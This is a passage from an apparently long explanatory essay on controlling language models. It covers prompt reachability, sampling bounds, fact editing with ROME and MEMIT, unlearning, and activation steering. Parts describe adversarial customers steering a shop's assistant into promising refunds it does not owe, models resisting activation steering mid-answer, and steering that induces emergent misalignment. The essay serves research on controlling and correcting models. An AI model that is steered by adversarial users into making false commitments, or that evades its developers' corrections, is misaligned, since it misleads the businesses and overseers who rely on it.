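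Bhargava, Looi and colleagues had already studied reachable sets in language models in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They used a search algorithm to find prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next token when placed before a short Wikipedia passage. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b with prompts of up to ten tokens. The passage's actual next token was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the target could be any token, the search succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. But prompts of four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

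These percentages are lower limits, since a better search might find prompts that this one missed. They also concern a single token, whereas the shop cares about whole replies. But they showed early on that a prompt can produce outputs that are very improbable in ordinary use.

### How many prompts to try

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the sets by sampling. They sort the possible outputs into *N* categories, draw inputs at random, and record which categories appear. They treat any category whose probability is below a small threshold *p* as negligible.

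The number of samples needed follows from a short argument. If a category comes up with probability at least *p*, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *m* independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *N* such categories, the chance of missing at least one is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, one needs

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)).

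The *N* is there because *m* samples cannot land in more than *m* categories.

Suppose that the shop sorts its assistant's replies into those that promise a refund it does not owe and those that don't, so that *N* = 2. With δ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, the formula gives 367.04, so the shop needs 368 samples. It can then be 95% confident that it has seen at least one example of any category that makes up 1% or more of the replies. Looking for rarer behaviour quickly becomes expensive:

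| Smallest probability that counts (*p*) | Samples needed (*N* = 2, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 |
| 0.0001 | 36,887 |

For small *p* the requirement is roughly ln(*N*/δ)/*p*, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 while keeping *p* at 0.01 raises the number only from 368 to 597.

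The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works, yet its bound was not very loose in a check on one model. The bound was 104 samples, and about 40 would have been enough.

Estimating the controllable set means repeating this procedure from many openings and keeping only the values reached from every one. Under the relaxed definition used here, a value counts as controllable if it can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of openings. The number of openings must be at least log(εδ_C)/log(1 − α), where ε is the error allowed in the estimated set and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, this requires 57 openings, each with its own batch of samples.

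### Asking small models for a given formality

In the main experiment with language models, Cheng and colleagues asked a model for a very short story with a given formality from 0 to 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score was off, the next prompt included the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns. The models were SmolLM3-3B, with about 3 billion weights, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with about 4 billion each.

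In the zero-shot version, the model received only the request. None of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to produce formal text. In the five-shot version, the first prompt also contained five examples, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to a sentence beginning "Kind sir" at 100%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09.

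The transcripts suggest that Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example closest to the requested score and change a few words. When asked for 25.65%, it first wrote that it was tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After one correction, it complained about the rain instead and scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it got stuck on variations of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", which all scored above 99%, despite repeated feedback that they were too formal.

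Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, all tested zero-shot, the larger ones could reach more of the formality range, but their accuracy improved much less after the first few billion weights. Even the 14-billion model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, when answers with formality chosen at random would have missed by 0.33.

So a model may produce every value and still not produce the one that someone asks for. The clearest examples in the same study are two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL. Both produced pictures across the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1. Coverage also varied between tasks in ways that would have been hard to predict. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for odd or even numbers, yet covered only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average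 word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range but was not fully controllable on odd and even numbers.

These models are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what the leading models can do. The tasks were also much simpler than running a support desk. The guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and scoring method that the researchers chose, so "not controllable" here means not controllable by the prompts tested. A model that fails with one template might succeed with a better one, and the researchers had checked by hand that some prompt could produce the formality scores they were asking for.

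The method's practical advantage is that it requires no explanation of the model. However, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot identify why a model is uncontrollable.

### When users choose inputs too

Control theory usually assumes that whoever chooses the inputs wants the system to behave as intended. In the formality experiment, every prompt pushed the model towards the target. But the shop writes only the system prompt. Its customers write the rest of the input, and some of them want refunds that the shop does not owe.

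This changes what reachability means. If some prompt leads to a wrongly promised refund, that output is in the reachable set, and the larger the set, the more a determined customer can get. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) argues mathematically that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, in the sense that suitable prompts can steer it to any meaningful sentence, and concludes that an adversary could do the same. The result rests on idealised assumptions about training, but it illustrates that a model that follows inputs well will follow them from anyone.

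The shop needs bad outputs to be unreachable whatever its customers type. Let *s* be the system prompt and *v* the customer's messages. In the ordinary sense, an output is reachable if some pair of *s* and *v* produces it. The shop instead has to find one *s* that keeps the output acceptable for every *v*. For example, suppose the output is *s* + *v* and anything above 10 is a failure. If *v* is fixed, the shop can produce any output by choosing *s*, so the system is perfectly controllable. But if the shop has to choose *s* first and the customer can then choose any number, no *s* is safe. If *v* must lie between −5 and 5, setting *s* to 0 is enough.

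The shop would also be safe if it could act after seeing *v*. Soatto and colleagues proposed something similar, with safeguards in the process that picks each word to turn the model away before it reaches a forbidden state. They compared this to a robot planning a path around obstacles. The approach assumes that someone can define the forbidden states, which is harder for misleading promises than for physical obstacles.

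Sampling is of limited help in checking a requirement that covers every possible input. One bad reply proves that bad replies are reachable, but 368 good replies show only that bad ones are probably rare for inputs drawn from the same distribution. Customers trying to get around the rules do not draw their messages from that distribution, and neither did the search algorithm that Bhargava and colleagues used.

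Bhargava and colleagues proved one result of the kind the shop needs, since it rules out whole classes of prompt at once. It concerns self-attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The text already present contributes to a self-attention layer's output, and part of that contribution may point away from the desired output. If that part is larger than *k* times a certain constant, no prompt of *k* tokens can cancel it and produce the desired output. The constant depends on the layer's weights, the text already present and a limit on how large the prompt's numerical representation can be. But the theorem covers only a single layer, and a language model stacks many of them with other components in between. The bound also rules out less as the prompt gets longer, and customers can write long messages.

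Controllability also requires less than correction does, because the system only has to reach the desired state, not stay there. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B often overshot the requested formality from one turn to the next, even when given the target and their last score. A correction to the shop's assistant has to last without a tester explaining after every reply what was wrong with it.

Kalman also took the machine as given and asked what inputs could do to it. A language model's developer has more freedom. In *When control meets large language models*, a review of work that joins control theory and language models, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) count edits to a model's parameters and interventions on its activations as means of control, alongside prompts. In terms of the linear example, a developer with access to the model's internals may be able to change *B*, or even *A*, while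 a deployer can only choose *u*.

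## Editing the weights where a fact is stored

A developer who has the weights can change the model itself, not just its inputs. If the model gets one fact wrong, retraining it is expensive and may alter other behaviour. Researchers have therefore hoped to find the weights that store the fact and change only those. Orgad and colleagues count such repairs among the most useful things interpretability could offer, but call them "not yet fully practical". This approach assumes that researchers can locate a fact and that its location is the right place to change it.

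### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method for locating facts, causal tracing. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each of its layers combines self-attention, which passes information between tokens, with a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of activations. Causal tracing runs the model three times:

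1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one internal state, at one token and one layer, with the state saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual.

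The effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single state recovers much of the lost probability, that state carried information the answer depended on. The researchers repeat the restored run for each token and layer to map where the effects are largest.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of that subject's name.

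### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this, they devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix of weights. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. Here the key represents the Space Needle, and the new value has to make the model place it in Paris. The edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

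- *W* is the original matrix, in the feed-forward part of one chosen layer.
- *k* is the key, the list of numbers that enters *W* when the model reads the end of "Space Needle". ROME averages it over 50 short random openings, so that it depends less on the preceding text.
- *v* is the new value, the output of *W* that would lead the model to answer "Paris". ROME searches for it numerically, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
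- *C* records how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia.
- Λ is the required change in output, *v* − *Wk*, divided by a number that makes it come out at the right size.

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, so the new fact is stored. For any other key *q*, the output changes by Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q*, which is small if *q* overlaps little with *k*. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the output for a key whose dot product with *k* is 0.1 changes by a tenth as much as the output for *k*. ROME therefore disturbs other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited key.

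Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more likely than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded every time with the original wording and 96.4% of the time with rewordings. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded every time with the original wording, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

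On average, edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects, which seemed to confirm the explanation. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a research tool rather than a practical way to maintain a model. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After the edit above, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" may still lead to the Space Needle. A later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once across several layers. Another, AlphaEdit, restricts changes to the weights to directions that should leave a sample of existing knowledge unaffected.

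### Does the location matter?

Averages can hide what happens to individual facts. If tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, we would expect editing each fact at its own layer to work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers and tried a ROME edit at the same layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

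Tracing barely helped predict which edits would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little failure to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to explain, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. The main result also held for rewordings, for another model, and for a second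 way of locating facts.

The partial exception was fact forcing. In this task, the researchers added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and then edited the weights to make the model give the right answer anyway. When they edited by fine-tuning, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained a further 3% of the variance. This gain was small but statistically significant, and the choice of layer still mattered far more. Few people need a model to answer questions about a subject obscured by noise, however, and even on this task, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

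The finding is surprising because tracing does identify causes in Woodward's sense, since restoring a state changes the answer. But that state consists of activations, and the experiment shows where information passes while the model answers one prompt. Someone editing the model needs to know which change to the weights will produce a different answer, which Hase and colleagues argue is a separate question.

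They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Since information builds up from layer to layer, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. They have a reservation about this idea because models work badly when their layers are swapped around, so it ought to matter where information enters.

Later evidence supports the idea that editing a fact can work in many places in a model. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 1,000 facts, changing one part of the model at a time. They tried 160 places in Llama-3-8B, and nearly all of them allowed almost perfect success on the edited questions. Edits in early layers carried over best to reworded questions, while edits in later layers did the least damage to general abilities. The researchers learned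 this by testing the places, not by tracing where facts are stored.

### What else should have changed

Correcting one fact usually requires changing others. If a model learns that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami rather than Paris Saint-Germain, it should also change its answer about the country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) tested thousands of such edits, keeping only the edits that had worked and the follow-up questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy on those questions was only 38% to 66% for ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to work out the weight changes).

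Accuracy varied greatly with the type of question. The models nearly always gave the edited answer when a question used another name for the same subject. When a question required a logical inference from the new fact, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them. ROME's formula may explain why inferences are hard, since the value *v* is calculated to produce a particular answer about a particular subject, without accounting for what follows from that answer.

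In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it gave no real answer, writing something like "unknown", and in the rest its answer was irrelevant or wrong in a new way. Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On the same Llama model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

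### Letting the model finish its answer

Much of the early success of editing came from lenient tests. In a common method called teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model gets credit for predicting "Röntgen" after the tester supplies "Wilhelm Conrad", even if it would have started with a different name. The tester also stops the model once it has produced as many tokens as the correct answer contains.

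Users see a model's full answer, including anything it adds after the correct words. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated or contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", of which the old procedure would have scored only "April 1st". In a controlled test on Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

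Single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded an average of 38.5% of the time across six methods in realistic question answering, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. One method that almost never worked, at 1.2%, lowered that average. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, so realistic testing greatly reduced their success but did not make them useless. The gap between test methods can be wider after many edits. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), MEND scored 51.5% after 1,000 edits when the test compared the probabilities of answers, but 1.8% when the model had to write the answers.

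Models that reason before answering can also undo an edit during that reasoning. In an example from *CRANE* (2026), researchers tried to make such a model identify a picture of the Central Library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Accuracy was near-perfect when measured with teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it correctly identified the library in its reasoning and rejected the false answer. A true correction could fail in the same way if it conflicted with what the model had learned elsewhere.

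### Many edits, retrieval and fine-tuning

Anyone maintaining a product will need to correct more than one fact. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 ROME edits one after another, only 0.1% of the new facts survived in realistic tests on each of three models. Accuracy on unrelated questions also fell below 3%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, they edited 100 facts in five batches, and the first batch deteriorated sharply as they added the others.

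The same happened with real updates. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compiled about 506,000 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, a method designed for long sequences of updates, avoided collapse but had lost its gains by 10,000 updates.

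Editing researchers had long used fine-tuning as a weak point of comparison, but it worked much better when they ran it normally. Yang, Tang and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set repeatedly. This change alone raised one method's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B. The researchers then also trained on small batches and changed only a well-chosen part of the model. The table compares this version with three editing methods on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits, with the model writing its answers freely. RLEdit is a newer relative of MEND.

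| Method | Edited questions answered as intended | Reworded questions | General ability (57.3 before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 |
| Localised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |

Localised fine-tuning was also fast, taking about 0.3 seconds per edit compared with 10 seconds for MEMIT. On a model with 72 billion weights, it handled 100,000 edits with 99.8% success, while general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. This is a large improvement on the collapses above, but success on reworded questions was 57.6%, and the evaluation did not cover implied facts. To add a correction later, the developer has to keep the earlier ones and train on them again.

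Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. Thede and colleagues stored the updated facts in a database and added the two most relevant entries to each question. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on the stored questions and 78.6% on rewordings, far ahead of the editing methods. It at most doubled the time needed to answer. A form of fine-tuning that gradually blended in each round of changes also beat the editing methods, but not retrieval. Retrieval helped little with questions that combined two updated facts, because the system found both only 10% of the time.

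Retrieval is therefore the better choice for a fact that changes often. The shop can correct its refund period by updating the policy page, and undo a mistake just as easily. If the model must answer without retrieval, the developer would do better to fine-tune it on all the corrections together than to edit the weights one correction at a time. Neither study compared retrieval directly with the improved fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of retrieval's advantage remains.

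### Erasing a fact

Retrieval cannot remove information a model has already memorised, such as a person's phone number. The location of that information may matter more for erasing it than for replacing it. An edit that replaces an answer only has to override the old one, which it may be able to do from many places, but an edit that erases the answer for good has to deal with whatever would let it return.

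Researchers usually have no independent way to check where a model stores something. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the locations themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. They then applied existing methods for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, and checked whether these methods changed the weights assigned to the details being removed.

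SimNPO suppressed email addresses in the smaller model better than the other methods did, but it did not single out the weights that stored them. It scored 0.515 for location, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that knew the right weights in advance scored 0.915.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the erased addresses again, up to 200 times per person. AlphaEdit and another method that tries to locate knowledge first leaked many of the addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method that used the known locations leaked the fewest, though SimNPO matched it on phone and driving licence numbers.

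This result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who also tried erasing facts but measured whether the old answer became less likely, not whether further training could bring it back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had already proposed a related distinction, hypothesising that a robust edit should target the place where a model looks a fact up rather than the later stage where it extracts the answer, because another prompt might extract the same information by a different route.

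The method that did best in *LACUNA* depended on knowledge that nobody has about an ordinary model. Such a model may not keep a fact in a small set of weights, or may use the same weights for things the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examined the second problem by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models that kept different knowledge more separate forgot the target knowledge with less damage to the rest. Boglioni and colleagues suggest creating this separation during training by confining sensitive data to particular weights. A developer would then have to decide before training which data it might later need to remove.

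## Steering a model through its internal activations

A developer can also alter a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers call this steering. Unlike an edit to the weights, steering can vary from one request to the next, and the developer can switch it off at any time. It also seems to give researchers a direct way to use an explanation of a model to correct it. If they can find the activations that represent a property, such as agreement with the user, perhaps they can strengthen or weaken that property.

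### Probes and steering vectors

Suppose the developer of the shop's model wants to stop it from giving in to customers who are not entitled to refunds. The developer collects conversations in which the model gave in and others in which it kept to the policy, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. Each conversation yields a list of numbers, *h*, taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens. In one popular model with 7 billion weights, the list has 3,584 numbers.

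A probe learns to predict from *h* which group a conversation belongs to. The usual choice is logistic regression:

*P* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any total into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *P* is high for conversations in which the model gave in and low for the others. Researchers then test the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on. They often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

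A steering vector can come from the same recordings. The simplest recipe, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out alongside several others, takes the difference between two averages:

*d* = (mean of *h* where the model gave in) − (mean of *h* where it did not)

Researchers usually scale *d* to length 1. While the model runs, they replace *h* at the chosen layer with

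*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength. The shop's developer would make α negative, to push the model away from giving in. Finding a good value takes trial and error, because a small α may do nothing and a large one can garble the text. Another option is to remove whatever part of *h* lies along *d*, which gives *h*′ = *h* − (*d*·*h*)*d*.

Some researchers instead steer along the direction defined by the probe's weights, *w*. This may seem the better choice because that direction best detects the property.

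### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

An example with two dimensions shows why it may not be. Suppose a model sorts patients' messages and its activations at some layer consist of two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂. They vary independently around the averages below, each following a bell curve.

| | Average in dangerous cases | Average in harmless cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
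| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rest of the model does not use *h*₁ and raises an alarm whenever *h*₂ is above 1, so it catches 50% of the dangerous cases and raises false alarms in 31% of the harmless ones.

The best linear probe weights each number by the difference between its two averages, divided by its variance. That gives 2/0.25 = 8 for *h*₁ and 1/4 = 0.25 for *h*₂. The probe relies almost entirely on *h*₁, and its AUROC is 99.8%. Scaled to length 1, its direction is (0.9995, 0.031). The difference between the averages is (2, 1), which scales to (0.894, 0.447). The direction that affects the alarm most is (0, 1). This is what happens when someone adds each of them to every case with α = 3:

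| Direction added | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% |
| Probe's direction | 52% | 33% |
| Difference between averages | 75% | 57% |
| (0, 1) | 93% | 84% |

Steering along the probe's direction has almost no effect, because it mostly changes a number that the rest of the model doesn't use. Steering along the other two directions catches many more dangerous cases, but false alarms rise even faster, because it makes the same change for every patient. To do better, the developer has to use each case's value of *h*₁. Adding (0, 1) only when *h*₁ is above 1 would catch 92% of the dangerous cases and keep false alarms at 32%. But a developer who trusts the probe that much could use it to raise the alarm directly, without steering.

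### Four attempts to correct a medical model

Real models can show a similar gap between detection and control. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models read 400 short patient cases and were asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%). A probe trained on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

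The researchers tried four ways of turning the information in the activations into better answers:

- **Concept steering.** This used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust. It flagged 51 hazards (35%) unaided. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard.
- **Autoencoder features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then set the top 20 to their average level in the hazards that Qwen had flagged.
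- **Activation patching.** They subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from those for flagged hazards and added the resulting vector at layer 22. They chose the layer using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into predictions of the next word.
- **Truthfulness separator vector.** They calculated the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe had done best, and added it there.

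The last two methods are thus almost the same procedure applied at neighbouring layers. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it undid. The concept-steering results cover only cases that a physician wrote for the study.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
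| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering broke more answers than it corrected and did no better than changing concepts at random. It worked best when the hazard concepts were switched off, though their names suggest that switching them on should help. Steering with the autoencoder features had no effect. At low strength, the separator vector also did no better than a random direction.

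At high strength, the separator vector raised the number of flagged hazards from 65 to 80, or from 45% to 56%. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10, but a random direction at α = 5 made the results worse, so the improvement was probably specific to the separator vector. This vector was at an angle of about 60 degrees to the direction that best separated hazardous from harmless cases. As in the two-dimensional example, detecting hazards and getting the model to flag them involved different directions.

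### How much did the model know?

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model failed to act on near-perfect knowledge, and they suspect a fundamental limit on steering. Both inferences depend on details of the experiment.

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 were real messages and notes about patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which source a case came from. Calling every physician-written case hazardous would catch 91.7% of the hazards and mislabel 26.6% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 83%. The paper does not discuss this shortcut or give the probe's score for each source separately.

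However, the overall score limits how much the shortcut can explain. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one hazardous and one harmless case, that the probe ranks correctly. The probe misranked about 1.8% of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, or roughly 680. In 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs, the physician wrote both cases, so recognising the source would not help. Even if all the mistakes fell among these pairs, the probe would have ranked about 92% of them correctly.

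The probe's results are less reassuring on the real messages, which are the kind of text a deployed system would receive. These messages include only 12 hazards, so they form just 2,256 pairs, and the probe's AUROC on them could be as low as about 70%.

A high probe score does not show that the model "knew" which cases were hazardous. The probe learned what physicians counted as a hazard from about 320 labelled cases at a time, whereas the model had only a short instruction. The probe also reached 96% at the earliest layer, where the activations are still close to the input words, so much of what it detected may have been vocabulary. A classifier trained on the words alone would have been a useful comparison.

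The researchers calculated their gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which measure different things. The probe's accuracy across all cases was 96%, and the model's was 70%. The scoring also underrated the model, because a reply counted as flagging a hazard only if it contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". A good reply to the 21 privacy hazards might contain no such phrase. When the researchers refined their scoring, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, a much larger change than any of the four methods produced.

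Basu and colleagues had to train their own autoencoder because none was available for this model, and they used only the same 400 cases. Nearly 9% of its features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. Surprisingly, replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction did not change any answers. The researchers think later layers compensated, but the intervention may not have worked as they intended.

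The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A method that made the model flag every patient would correct every missed hazard without undoing any correct detection. The separator vector pushed harmless cases in the same direction as hazardous ones, so its gain may have come with more false alarms.

The experiment is still good evidence that adding one vector at one layer left most of a small model's misses uncorrected. It provides much less evidence about larger models or steering several layers at once, which the researchers suggest trying.

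### When steering vectors fail

Steering has also disappointed outside medicine. According to Orgad and colleagues, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for methods of steering language models, showed that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods. This is a serious objection to using steering for correction, because anyone can write a prompt without the access to activations that steering requires.

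Steering may also help on average but fail in individual cases. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Earlier research had found that steering worked for only some of these behaviours, and that even vectors with a good average effect could push some answers the wrong way. Braun found that vectors were more reliable when the individual pairs of training examples differed in similar directions. Vectors built for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun's explanation is that many behaviours do not correspond to a single straight line through the space of activations.

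A developer may be able to predict which steering vectors will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested 38 sets of multiple-choice questions on six models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They divided the squared distance between two groups' average activations by the total variance within the groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation in that effect. They did not test whether separating the groups better would make steering work better, or how steering affected free-form text.

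This result need not conflict with that of Basu and colleagues, whose medical probe separated hazardous inputs from harmless ones almost perfectly. Bhattarai and Alhanai instead compared answers that showed a behaviour with answers that did not. The separator vector distinguished flagged hazards from missed ones, which is closer to the behaviour that needed to change, and its AUROC was only 81%.

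A single label, such as "refusal", can also cover several mechanisms. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction was enough to control the refusals that safety training produces. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in other contexts, such as when an instruction told the model to decline everything. A developer who tested a "refusal vector" only on the kind of refusal used to build it would not discover this limitation.

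Some models partly undo steering while answering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started a much better explanation. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

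Much of this recovery seems to be a reaction to the text already in the answer. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But the existing text did not fully explain why the steered model stayed on the subject after correcting itself. The researchers also found 26 internal features that contributed to the restarts, and switching them off reduced restarts by a quarter.

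A rate of 3.8% would not ruin most corrections, and the count includes only answers in which the model openly started again. However, instructing the model to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the rate in Llama-3.3-70B to 14.8%. A deployer could write such an instruction for ordinary reasons and unknowingly weaken steering that the developer had added. It is uncertain how far this applies to corrections, because AE Studio, where most of the team works, notes that the team tested only harmless distractions.

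Steering can also affect behavior it was not meant to change. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a vector built from one narrow task could make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Developers therefore have to test a steered model as widely as a retrained one.

### Where steering has worked

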